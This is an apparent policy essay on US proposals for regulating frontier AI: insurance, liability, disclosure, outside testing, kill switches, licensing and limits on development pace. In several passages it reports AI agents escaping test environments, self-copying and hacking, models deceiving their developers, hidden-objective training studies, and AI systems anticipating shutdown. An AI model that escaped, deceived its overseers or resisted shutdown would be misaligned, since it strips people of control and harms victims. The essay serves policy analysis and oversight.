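For insurance to make companies more careful, they must be taking too little care for a reason that an insurer can correct, such as limited assets, a race for customers or overconfidence. This is most likely for rare, very large accidents that hurt people other than customers, because those people can't punish the company by buying elsewhere. Trout's example is a model that copies itself to other servers during testing and commits serious cybercrimes. OpenAI's agents did something similar the following summer when they escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face.

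The insurer must also be able and willing to make its customers safer. It can inspect them, charge riskier ones more, make them bear part of each loss, or refuse to cover them. American car insurers jointly funded an institute that develops safety technology and rates how well cars protect people in crashes. In other industries, insurers have tried to win business by setting premiums too low, or have helped customers avoid liability through superficial compliance.

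Trout finds that frontier AI meets the first condition but won't meet the second by default, partly because ordinary policies typically exclude catastrophic risks. To meet it, lawmakers would have to require catastrophe cover and encourage a single specialised insurer for the few major developers, ideally a mutual, which its customers own. They should also bar a developer from relying on an insurer that it alone owns, since the risk would stay with the developer. A broad requirement to buy cheap, shallow cover would be worse. Trout works for a company that insures AI. The company didn't fund the research but would presumably benefit from more demand for such insurance.

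The plan seems sound for losses the mutual can cover. But a mutual of five or six developers can pay out only what its members and outside backers have put in, and it has no record of AI catastrophes to use in setting premiums. Nuclear power offers a precedent for dealing with limited funds. Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes making the developer alone liable, without proof of fault, up to a cap covered by compulsory insurance. The cap makes the risk insurable but leaves others to bear any harm above it. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* proposes that the government cover this excess and charge developers a fee based on their risk. The fee could influence a company's behaviour even if the government could never pay the full claim, though officials would face the same difficulty in setting it.

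### Harm that no person directed

When an AI agent acts on its own, courts may struggle to identify a wrongdoer. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate hearing that reports on the summer's hacks would read like a criminal indictment if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee". But *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) explains that the main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires prosecutors to prove intent, and nobody at OpenAI told the agents to break in. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer quoted by Johnson, argues that developers can no longer plead ignorance after several such incidents. However, a developer can know that an accident may happen again without intending it.

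Under a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, a developer would face criminal and civil liability if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and didn't take reasonable precautions (葉, 2026, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*). The person or company operating an agent would be liable for knowingly letting it recklessly cause damage. The bill would make prosecution much easier, but it covers only hacking.

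Victims can already sue a developer for negligence, for instance over a badly built sandbox. They may get nothing if the developer was careful, or if they can't prove it was careless. Stanciuc reports Weil's warning that an AI agent might do something for which a person would be prosecuted, and nobody would be responsible under existing law.

Salib and Goldstein (2024), in *AI Risk and the Law of AGI*, consider future systems that pursue their own goals. They argue that threatening such a system with punishment wouldn't deter it, because a system whose goals conflict with people's already expects them to switch it off and has nothing more to lose. They propose giving AGI systems rights to make contracts, own property and bring basic tort claims.

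The argument comes from game theory. Suppose peace is worth 3 to each side and open conflict is worth 1. A surprise attack on a peaceful opponent is worth 4 to the attacker and 0 to the victim. Whatever one side does, the other does better by attacking, so both attack and end up with 1 instead of 3. Now suppose they can also trade, with, for example, people supplying computing power and the AI system supplying a cure for a cancer. If continued trade adds 5 to the value of peace, peace is worth 8, and neither side gains by attacking a peaceful partner. But with these numbers, a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking, so trade prevents conflict only if each side trusts the other to keep trading.

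Salib and Goldstein reject giving AI systems a simple right not to be switched off, because people couldn't credibly promise to respect it. For contracts to work, AI systems would also need property rights, so they could keep what they earned, and the right to sue in tort, so people couldn't take it back by threats.

The main objection is that these rights could help a hostile system gather the money and resources it needs to displace people. Salib and Goldstein take this seriously, but they argue that trade can remain worthwhile even if AI systems do every job better than people, because a system whose time is extremely valuable gains by paying people to do less valuable work. They add that a system with property has something to lose, so courts could use fines to deter it from buying weapons or trying to make itself more intelligent.

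The first reply shows that an AI system would gain something from trade, but not that it would gain more than it could by taking the land and energy that people use. The second works only while courts can find and seize the system's property, which would be difficult if the system could hide money under other names or spread copies of itself across several countries. A legislature would also struggle to withdraw these rights once AI systems had contracts with millions of people.

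## Proposals for duties and approval before release

Liability relies on developers' fear of having to pay damages later. Several bills before Congress would instead impose duties before a model's release. The mildest proposals would require developers to publish a safety plan. Others would have outsiders test the model, let the government block it, forbid its release without approval, or limit how fast companies may build stronger ones.

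### The 2023 blueprint

Much of this goes back to *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), a paper by Markus Anderljung, Hadfield, Kolt and others. It starts from three difficulties: dangerous abilities can appear in a model unexpectedly, developers can't reliably prevent misuse of a deployed model, and the abilities soon spread to other people's models. The paper therefore proposes safety standards, registration and reporting requirements so that officials know what companies are building, and some way of getting companies to comply, which could be voluntary certification, fines, or a licence to deploy or even train a model.

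Anderljung and colleagues suggested that developers assess a model's risks before deployment, let outsiders examine the model, use the results to decide whether to deploy it, and keep monitoring it afterwards. Most later proposals include some version of these steps but differ on who should judge the results.

Licensing had powerful supporters in 2023. OpenAI openly advocated it for the strongest models, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. A framework from Sen. Blumenthal would have required companies developing models like GPT-4 to register with an independent oversight body, which could have audited them. To get a licence, they would have needed programmes for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and incident reporting. Sen. Hassan's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks* announced a later bipartisan bill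 to create an AI Safety Review Office to address weapons and cyber risks. Neither proposal became law, and CSIS describes a dramatic political shift against regulation.

Opinion shifted back over the summer of 2026. Early that year Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, co-sponsored a bill for voluntary testing standards. By October she wanted federal standards, continuous testing and independent audits, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

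### Federal disclosure

The FRONTIER Act began as part of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it as a separate bill on 23 July, seven weeks after the draft appeared. The bill's disclosure duties resemble California's. A large developer would have to write, publish and follow a safety framework that covers both internal use and release, according to Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026).

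The July bill went further than California by giving an under secretary 180 days to set minimum requirements for these frameworks. Officials could presumably reject a framework that left out a required topic. That would help with vague plans, but the developer of Heron, the hypothetical model that is good at biology, might still be able to choose a lenient limit of 40 points for how much its model may help novices. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) says that even the revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards.

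The under secretary could also raise the bill's thresholds for computation, revenue and spending. This would help if ordinary models kept growing and the law began to cover companies with harmless products. Trahan's summary doesn't mention a power to lower them, which officials would need if small models became dangerous.

Federal disclosure could also produce better incident reports. Most of California's incident categories require actual harm, but the Great American AI Act's definition of a critical safety incident did not, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains. However, the draft dropped California's category for models that deceive their developers. Congress could easily require companies to report both this kind of deception and incidents that harm nobody, such as a model's escape.

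### Testing by outsiders

Disclosure rules leave testing to the company. The next group of proposals would require someone else to test the model before release. But this testing can achieve little if the law lets the company ignore the result or release the model before the testers finish.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found two weaknesses in a framework built around mandatory evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests advanced models. CAISI couldn't block a model, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The institute concluded that the requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up.

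Suppose five developers each release six major models a year, and a thorough evaluation takes one team six weeks. A team can finish about eight evaluations a year, so CAISI would need four teams to test all thirty models. With two teams, nearly half the models could be released without a completed test, even though the law would appear to require one for each.

A deadline is still useful, because without one an understaffed agency could hold up a safe model indefinitely. Legislators could let officials extend the deadline once if they explain which test is unfinished, and make the developer pay for delays it caused by withholding access. They would also have to fund the agency's review teams.

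The proposals differ on who should do the testing. Senators negotiating a separate bill in September were divided on this, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan 2026). Amy Klobuchar, the senior Democrat in the talks, wanted developers to work with government experts, while Roll Call reports that the Republican Ted Cruz favoured a role for "independent judges".

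The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external deployment. Three House members released a draft on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. Senator Schiff had argued for independent monitors inside companies in September, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), but Schiff's own bill, the MONITOR Act, relies on independent verification organisations for testing, as does the revised FRONTIER Act.

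Evaluators who work inside a company can see things that never reach a final report. In Heron's case, they might have watched the first test in which people got around the filters, before the company ran the better one. They could also examine a model that the company never planned to sell. But they may start to think like their hosts, as happened when Boeing employees did much of the safety analysis for the aviation authority. Government salaries and regular rotation between companies would reduce this risk, though rotation would also leave evaluators with less of the familiarity that makes them useful.

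### Do governments have the skill?

A common objection to compulsory testing is that the people who best understand frontier models work for their developers, which can pay far more than a government. An evaluator who knows less than the company may demand useless tests or miss a subtle problem. The institute notes that a private assessment industry would also have to start from scratch, so handing the work to private firms wouldn't end the shortage of experts.

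The small number of companies makes the task more manageable. The institute counts roughly five frontier labs. Testing them might take a few dozen excellent people. The institute also suggests that government testing might be faster and more independent than testing by a new private industry.

The government also already has some of the necessary knowledge. A Democratic committee aide told Roll Call that testing whether a model helps with biological or nuclear weapons might need national security expertise, while an outside group might be better at checking whether agents deceive their operators or escape from tests. This division seems sensible because officials can't safely give every private auditor the secrets needed to judge whether a model's advice on nuclear weapons is correct.

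But government evaluators can make dangerous mistakes too. In tests run by the UK's AI Security Institute, agents took unsanctioned action nineteen times. A law that gives these evaluators access to the strongest models should hold their test environments to at least the standard it sets for companies.

### Regulatory markets

Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed a more ambitious role for private firms in what they call a regulatory market. A government sets an outcome, such as a maximum level of risk, and licenses private regulators that show they can achieve it. Every AI developer has to buy the services of one of these regulators. The regulators compete to develop better and cheaper methods, and the government supervises them and withdraws the licences of those that fail.

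This approach spares officials from designing each test. One private regulator might watch a developer's agents continuously, and another might use teams of experts to attack them. A developer could switch to whichever method slowed its work least, as long as both achieved the required level of safety.

For that to work, the government has to be able to tell a good regulator from a lenient one. It can judge a firm that regulates delivery robots by counting crashes, but a private regulator that does nothing to prevent AI catastrophes may have the same record as an excellent one for ten years. The regulator that does nothing will also be cheaper, so developers will prefer it.

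Governments could instead test the regulators by giving them models with known hidden flaws. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Anthropic researchers trained a model with a secret objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, but the team without access to the model's weights and training data failed. A licensing authority could run similar exercises every year and revoke the licenses of firms that missed too many flaws. However, flaws that nobody planted may look different, so the exercises may not show how well a firm would find them.

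The July version of FRONTIER contained a modest form of this idea, since the under secretary would have licensed and overseen the verification organisations. In a full regulatory market, private firms would also develop the detailed rules.

Without licensing, competition among evaluators is more likely to lower standards. Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published in October, would require evaluators to register with the Commerce Department but let them certify themselves, according to *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026). Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the "least bothersome audits" at the lowest price.

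The draft would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. That rule would forbid a bonus for a favourable report, but the evaluator would still depend on the developer for its next contract. Legislators could fix this by collecting the same fees from developers and having Commerce assign the evaluators.

### Who can say no

To act on a bad test result, the developer first needs a way to switch the model off. Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) announced a bipartisan bill that would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that Senator Kennedy was also preparing a kill switch bill in September.

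A shutdown switch is useful when a developer wants to stop a model or has to obey an order to stop it, but it doesn't determine who can give that order or what evidence they need. The Senate negotiators' plan would create a duty of care requiring companies to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. It would also let the government block certain models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge those decisions in federal court.

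Under Anthropic's draft bill, the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court to block a model's release or use. It could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model evading its developer's controls.

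As news reports noted, the numbers in these thresholds match California's, but California's definition of catastrophic risk requires a "material" risk rather than an imminent one, and also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. Whether a risk is imminent could decide a case. Suppose an evaluator discovers that Heron's filters don't work and that the model can guide a beginner through making a virus. The evaluator has 72 hours after completing the assessment to report an imminent risk to Commerce. But a beginner might need months in a laboratory, and there may be no known person who is trying. Heron's developer could argue that the danger is serious but not imminent, so the evaluator had nothing to report and the court has no power to act.

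If Commerce decided to go ahead, it would have to build a case separate from the evaluator's. The judge would decide every question without deferring to either of them. Heron could stay on sale until the judge ruled, because there would be no order to enforce. A delay of a few weeks would be bad even with a closed model. If the developer published the weights during that time, winning the case would achieve very little.

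### The reaction to Anthropic's draft

People who usually agree with Anthropic about the risks strongly criticized the draft. Hashim argues that it was much weaker than FRONTIER and could make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today, because it would bar other agencies and officials from suspending one. The draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model on grounds of catastrophic risk. Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, and since the bill would override many state laws, only Congress could strengthen the rules.

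Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the draft made him "viscerally angry". He complained that the court would have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, users and the public, but not how the public might suffer without one. This complaint seems a little unfair, because the government would have to prove a risk of mass casualties before a judge considered any order. The criticism of the high threshold and slow procedure is much stronger.

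Anthropic replied that the bill reflected proposals it had advocated since June and called them "sensible policies". After the criticism continued, its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said that the bill's language on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He also suggested that later proposals would address some of the other problems. Hashim acknowledges that the draft improves on FRONTIER in some ways, with good rules on company security and provisions for containment failures and automated AI research.

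Anthropic also had an obvious reason to want a judge involved. In June it had about 90 minutes to comply with an order that gave no specific evidence. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, whom Hashim quotes, thinks the company worries more that the government will enforce rules against Anthropic than about whether it can enforce them against everyone. That may be true, but a company can be self-interested and still be right that officials shouldn't be able to shut down a product indefinitely by sending a letter.

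A short emergency hold would address both problems. Officials could stop a release for perhaps fourteen days on written evidence, and would then need a court's permission to extend the hold. If the officials were wrong, the developer would lose two weeks, whereas under Anthropic's draft the public would bear the risk throughout the court case. In Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the SAFE AI Act's sponsors describe something close to the initial hold, a "targeted emergency authority" over models that pose a serious and immediate danger. They also promise civil penalties for violations and "due process" for companies.

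### From a veto to a licence

The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Schiff introduced it on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues call it a full licensing regime that would formalise the Trump administration's current approach, which Conner also describes as de facto licensing. The other two bills would let the government block a model but would not require approval for every release.

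| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Who tests | What stops a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft | Leaked in October; revision promised | Registered evaluators, whom the developer may pay | A court order, if the risk is imminent |
| FRONTIER Act | Revised version from Trahan | Independent verification organisations | A government order |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the company | An order from the Commerce Secretary |
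| MONITOR Act | Introduced in the Senate | Independent verification organisations | The lack of an approval |

The difference between a veto and a licence matters most when officials are unsure or overworked, because if they do nothing, the developer can release the model under a veto system but not under a licensing system. A licence also requires the developer to show that Heron is safe enough, whereas officials with only a veto have to show that it is dangerous, using information that mostly belongs to the developer. A developer that needs a licence therefore takes a risk if it hides a bad test result, and it gets no approval if it fails to run a test.

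SAFE would not require a licence, but it comes close because models would have to meet safety standards set by the government. In some ways it is stricter than MONITOR, since a licensing system is only as strict as its standards for approval and would protect nobody if the regulator approved every application.

### What a developer would submit

The most natural application for a licence is a safety case, in which the developer argues that the risk is acceptable. *Safety Cases* (2024), by Joshua Clymer and colleagues, describes four kinds of argument that a developer might use:

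- The model can't cause a catastrophe, even if it tries or someone asks it to.
- The model could cause one, but controls such as filters, monitoring and restricted access would prevent it.
- The model could get around those controls, but it would behave well anyway.
- Other AI systems, which people have good reason to trust, judge that the model is safe.

Heron's developer can't use the first argument for biology, because the model more than doubled novices' scores in the developer's own study, so it would have to use the second. It might claim that fewer than one attempt in a thousand gets through the filters, that monitoring catches repeated attempts, and that only vetted researchers get the full biology features. Officials could then challenge each claim separately. If an outside tester got through the filters on the fiftieth attempt, officials would know that the claim about the filters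 had failed.

As models become stronger, developers will have to rely more on the last two arguments, which are much harder to check. A claim that a model would behave well even when nobody could stop it depends on tests that the model may recognise, or on an understanding of its inner workings that researchers don't yet have. The argument from trusted AI advisers requires developers to show that the advisers are safe too.

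### Tests can't prove safety

One objection to any system of approval is that testers can find a danger but can't prove that there isn't one. Suppose they make 3,000 independent attempts to get past Heron's filters and all of them fail. They can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below about 1 in 1,000 (dividing 3 by the number of attempts is a standard statistical rule for this). If criminals made a million similar attempts, up to about 1,000 might still succeed. Criminals may also try methods that the testers never thought of, and the calculation doesn't cover those.

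Official approval might even make people less careful. Hospitals and banks could treat a licensed model as harmless, and a developer facing a lawsuit would point to the licence.

But regulators approve drugs and aircraft without proof that they are safe. They decide whether the evidence is good enough for a particular use, and they can withdraw approval when new evidence appears. An AI licence could work the same way. It might cover Heron only with its filters and vetted users, and lapse if someone published a reliable way around these safeguards. If no test could provide good enough evidence for a more dangerous model, the regulator would have a reason to refuse a licence. This objection may therefore not support release without approval, since the developer would be relying on the same weak evidence.

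The harder problem is deciding how much uncertainty to accept. A regulator that demanded near-certainty of safety would refuse almost every powerful model, including those that help defenders find software flaws or researchers develop medicines. Requiring models to be "safe" doesn't settle how much uncertainty is acceptable, so Congress could set a more specific standard, such as no significant increase in the chance of a mass-casualty attack compared with tools already available. It could also require the regulator to publish its reasons for each decision where secrecy allows.

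### Large companies and open models

Approval also costs money, and large companies can afford it more easily. If an application costs $20 million, a company with $4 billion in annual revenue spends 0.5% of it, while one with $100 million spends 20%. A large developer can also hire former officials and wait out a delay that would bankrupt a start-up. David Sacks alleged "regulatory capture" in November, when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed legislation with similar features.

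Part of the answer is to require licences from only a few companies. A start-up that builds a customer service tool on someone else's model doesn't need its own licence, and a $20 million application would deter few of the companies that can afford a frontier training run. Free government testing would also help. But exempting a company merely for being small would be a mistake if its model had the same dangerous ability as a licensed one.

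Anthropic's October draft proposed weaker federal controls than the bill already before Congress, which makes it hard to explain simply as regulatory capture. A company that wanted to burden its rivals with paperwork could have supported tougher licensing. Large companies do gain from shaping the rules, however, and sometimes they gain most from keeping them weak. Whether a company wants tougher or weaker rules, legislators have good reason to write the text themselves and to hear from smaller developers and independent researchers.

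The effect on open-weight models is more serious. A regulator can license Heron on condition that its developer keeps the filters running and cuts off suspicious users, but a developer that publishes the weights can't promise either. The AI Kill Switch Act would raise the same problem unless it exempted open-weight models, because no developer can shut down copies on other people's computers. A strict approval system could therefore end the open release of the strongest models, along with much independent safety research and a useful source of competition.

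Regulators could limit the loss by asking how much danger a release would add. If an equally capable model were already free to download, refusing to approve another would protect few people. If Heron could do something that no open model could, regulators could require a delay while defenders prepared. The developer could also publish a version trained without the most dangerous biological data. None of this fully answers the objection, because for some models the right decision would be never to publish the weights. But someone who accepts that a model could help a novice kill thousands of people can't reasonably insist on an unconditional right to publish it.

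Cantwell's framework requires its federal standards to address open-source models. An approval system that covered only closed models would leave out open-source releases, which nobody can reverse.

### Limits in American law

Congress can clearly require approval for some dangerous products, as it does for new medicines and aircraft designs. Developers could argue that AI models are different because they produce or contain speech, and American courts are very suspicious of a "prior restraint", a government order that stops speech before it happens.

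The closest precedent concerns encryption. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel held that requiring a licence to publish encryption source code was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The full court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, so it isn't binding. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court agreed that code can be speech but allowed restrictions aimed at what the code does. Heron's weights are billions of numbers that no person can read for their meaning, which makes them look more like a machine than a book. Even so, a ban on publishing weights would be easier to challenge in court than a rule about selling access to a model.

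A law would be more likely to survive a court challenge if it targeted functions, such as designing a pathogen or breaking into a computer, and gave officials no say over a model's political opinions. Fast access to a judge would also help. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court held that the censor must carry the burden of proof and that any restraint before a prompt court decision must be brief. If courts applied those rules to AI, MONITOR's approval requirement would need short deadlines and quick court review. Anthropic's draft would probably satisfy the rules easily.

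Administrative law also makes it hard to build a lasting approval system on a vague law or one written for exports. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court said that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress before it claims a power of great economic and political importance. *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) ended the courts' practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute.

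This is an argument for a clear statute, which all three bills would provide. The Supreme Court reaffirmed in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) that Congress can leave technical details to an agency if it gives the agency a principle to follow. A bill that required Commerce to prevent mass-casualty attacks, listed the relevant abilities, and let the department update the tests would be much easier to defend in court than one that required it to make AI safe. An agency may find it harder to impose fines on its own, because the court ruled in *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024) that people accused of securities fraud had a right to a jury when the regulator sought civil penalties. A developer would probably claim the same right.

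### Limits on the pace of development

Approving models one at a time doesn't prevent a company from using one model to build a much stronger one before anyone understands the first. In July, more than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked for government support for an international effort to develop tools to control the pace of automated AI research, according to Rep. Whitesides. In response, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would direct CAISI to track the extent to which AI systems research and develop their successors without people. Monitoring wouldn't limit this research by itself, but officials need to observe the process to be able to control it.

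SAFE would go much further by letting CAISI require companies to specify and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or on the resources they use to develop frontier models, and to maintain specified levels of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research and development. As worded, companies would specify the bounds themselves, so the requirement might not restrict them much unless CAISI could reject bounds that were too loose.

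Limits on resources and limits on capabilities are both hard to design. Resources are easier to measure, but a limit on computation doesn't cap progress. If a company may only double its training computation each year, and better methods make each unit twice as effective over the same period, its effective computation can still quadruple. A limit on capabilities avoids this problem but needs a reliable scale. A company could slow its progress on the official tests while its models improved at research tasks the tests didn't cover, and even an honest company may not know how capable a model will be before training it.

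In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed a simpler limit, a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. The plan also includes compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies and a government power to block risky training. Amodei opposes a general pause. The plan would require considerably more than the draft bill that Amodei's company had circulated a month earlier.

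The wait would limit how quickly each generation of models could help build the next. Even if AI systems could design and train a successor in a day, a 90-day wait would allow only about four generations a year, and a 60-day wait about six. Evaluators could use the wait to study each model before it influenced the next. Compliance would also be fairly easy to check, because engineers have to grant a model access before it can do the research.

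Its weak point is the phrase "much stronger". A company could make twenty small improvements, each too small to trigger the rule, and end up with a model far stronger than the one evaluators last examined. Regulators could close this loophole by comparing each new version with the last fully evaluated model instead of the version just before it. They would also need to stop companies from moving the research to a country without the rule. An American law could stop American companies from doing this, but not their foreign rivals.

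Stanciuc reports that Senator Bernie Sanders wants to ban superintelligence. A ban avoids the question of how fast AI should advance, but officials would have to recognise a forbidden system before anyone finished building it. SAFE's bounds and Amodei's waiting period would let officials act on changes they can measure during development. SAFE is also the only one of the three bills in the table that currently has a Republican sponsor, since Obernolte has not formally joined Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act. SAFE would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers almost immediately, but most of its other measures, which Hashim and colleagues call the strongest in the three bills, would take effect only after 18 months.

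## Acting early or waiting for evidence

By the time most of the SAFE Act took effect, the strongest models might be very different from those its sponsors had in mind. Legislators who write rules now have to guess what the rules will need to cover, but if they wait for better evidence, the danger may arrive before they act. David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, described this problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*.

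### Collingridge's dilemma

Early in a technology's life, society can change it fairly easily but doesn't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow", as the book puts it in a passage quoted in Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. Businesses and households depend on the technology by then. The early ignorance is hard to avoid because, as *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains, a new technology is still changing, and its effects become evident only as companies deploy it widely and people build their work around it.

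An official who wanted to regulate GPT-3 in 2020 would have had little reason to require secure test environments for AI agents that can hack, because GPT-3 was a program that wrote passable paragraphs. By 2026 the reason was obvious, but hundreds of millions of people were using AI models and several of the world's largest companies depended on selling them.

Collingridge offered several answers to the dilemma, though people often cite it as if it had none. Genus and Stirling report that he advised decision-makers to keep alternatives open, move in small steps, and prefer choices with a low "control cost", meaning the cost of correcting a mistake. Large irrigation schemes and nuclear power did badly on this test because they took years to build and needed expensive, specialised equipment. A frontier model that runs only on its developer's computers does fairly well, since the developer can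 withdraw it within hours, but a model whose weights anyone can download does very badly because the developer cannot recall the copies.

A reporting duty that officials can amend in a month is easier to correct than a new licensing agency, though even simple rules can prove hard to change.

### Rules that produce evidence

Bommasani and colleagues describe the AI version of this problem as an "evidence dilemma", a term they take from an international survey of AI safety research. Measures based on limited evidence may prove useless or unnecessary, but waiting for stronger evidence may leave society unprepared, especially if models improve in sudden leaps. When Ziosi and colleagues described the same dilemma in November 2026, they added that several risks had gone from hypothetical to documented in the year since California passed SB 53.

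Both groups favour early rules whose main purpose is to produce evidence. In *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) present SB 53 as a blueprint for transparency measures of this kind. Such rules help with Collingridge's dilemma because they reduce the early ignorance and are easy to change. If incident reports showed that agents had escaped from twelve test environments in a year, nine of them through the same kind of software flaw, legislators would know what to regulate next.

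Bommasani and colleagues also argue that lawmakers should accept evidence of a risk before it causes harm. People can predict that a nuclear weapon would do enormous damage without watching one explode. Simulations and theory can also be good evidence, and companies may already have plenty of evidence themselves. ExxonMobil's researchers projected global warming with an accuracy of 63% to 83%, while the company publicly stressed how uncertain the science was. Tobacco companies also had private research confirming that smoking was harmful. If a government waits for evidence that a company holds privately, the company can decide how long to delay regulation.

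Their history of the internet gives less support to the case for evidence-producing rules, because evidence of security weaknesses was public for years but nobody had the job of acting on it. A 1976 article documented 339 computer-related crimes from a single year, with an average loss of $544,000, and suggested ways to improve security. Policymakers responded to individual incidents but didn't fix the underlying weaknesses. In 1988 a graduate student released a program to count the computers on the internet, and it spread out of control to between 5% and 10% of them within a day. Even after that, the weaknesses remained and became part of the commercial internet.

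A law can reduce this problem by stating in advance which findings will trigger stronger duties. SB 53 instead leaves any response to a future legislature. Bommasani and colleagues' three main cases all involve early warnings that proved right, so they can't show how often such warnings are wrong.

### When an early rule pays

A simple formula helps to show what the two sides disagree about. Acting early pays if

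p × r × L > c + q × k

Here p is the chance that the danger arrives before a later rule could work, r is the share of the loss that the early rule would avert, and L is the loss. On the other side, c is the cost of the rule, q is the chance that it is poorly designed, and k is the harm from being stuck with a poor design.

Suppose, for illustration, that a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion and has a 2% chance of happening before a later rule could work, and that an early rule would avert 10% of the loss on average. The early rule's expected benefit is 0.02 × 0.1 × $1 trillion, or $2 billion. If the rule costs $500 million and has a 30% chance of a poor design that would cost another $2 billion, its expected cost is $500 million + $600 million, or $1.1 billion. The early rule is worth having in this case because its expected benefit exceeds its expected cost by $900 million.

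The table shows how the result changes with p and k while the other numbers stay the same.

| Chance the danger comes first (p) | k = $500 million | k = $2 billion | k = $10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | −$0.15 billion | −$0.6 billion | −$3 billion |
| 2% | +$1.35 billion | +$0.9 billion | −$1.5 billion |
| 10% | +$9.35 billion | +$8.9 billion | +$6.5 billion |

Someone who puts p at 10% should support the rule even if a mistake would be very harmful, and someone who puts it at 0.5% should oppose it even if a mistake would do little harm. At 2%, whether to support the rule depends on how hard it would be to fix.

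The value of p depends on when AI might cause a catastrophe, not only on whether it ever will. Someone who thinks a catastrophe is likely, but not for thirty years, should give p a low value because legislators would have plenty of time to act, while someone who thinks a catastrophe is unlikely but would come within two years if it came at all might give p a higher value. Many arguments about whether AI is dangerous enough to regulate are partly disagreements about when a catastrophe would happen.

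Whether acting early is worthwhile also depends on the kind of rule. Suppose a licensing system delays a model worth $40 billion a year to its users by three months. That adds $10 billion to c, for a total expected cost of $11.1 billion. If licensing averted half the loss instead of a tenth, its expected benefit at a p of 2% would be $10 billion, a little less than the cost. Someone who puts p at 2% could therefore find a reporting duty clearly worthwhile and licensing a close call.

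The formula is biased against early action because it assumes the later rule would be well designed. A legislature that waits may write its rule in the month after a disaster. If there were a 50% chance of such a rush, and a 60% chance that a rushed rule contained the same $2 billion mistake, waiting would also have an expected design cost of $600 million, which would cancel out the design cost of acting early.

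The formula can also make early action look too good when L is enormous. If the loss were $100 trillion, the early rule in the example would be worth its cost even if p were only about 0.011%. Almost any rule that averted some of the loss would pass this test, including two rules that contradicted each other. For losses on that scale, a particular rule still needs a separate argument that it would reduce the danger at all, since a poor rule might increase it, for instance by discouraging companies from testing.

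### Irreversible harm and learning from use

Economists use the term "option value" for the value of keeping a decision open until more information arrives. Suppose a new model has a 90% chance of being safe and bringing $10 billion of benefits, and a 10% chance of being unsafe and doing $50 billion of damage. Releasing it now has an expected value of $4 billion (0.9 × $10 billion − 0.1 × $50 billion). Waiting a year would lose $1 billion of the benefits, but if tests that year showed whether the model was safe, the developer could release it only if it was. The expected value would then be $8.1 billion (0.9 × $9 billion), so waiting is better.

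That answer assumes that the damage would be irreversible and that a year of tests would reveal something about the risk. If the developer could withdraw a harmful model quickly enough to limit the damage to $1 billion, releasing it now would be worth $8.9 billion, and waiting would be a mistake. If the damage were irreversible but the tests revealed nothing, the developer would face the same 10% chance of harm with fewer benefits left, and releasing after a year would be worth only $3.1 billion.

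In this example, waiting means delaying the technology, whereas in politics it usually means delaying the rule, which lets the technology go ahead. The same reasoning can support either delay, since it favours postponing whichever decision would be harder to undo.

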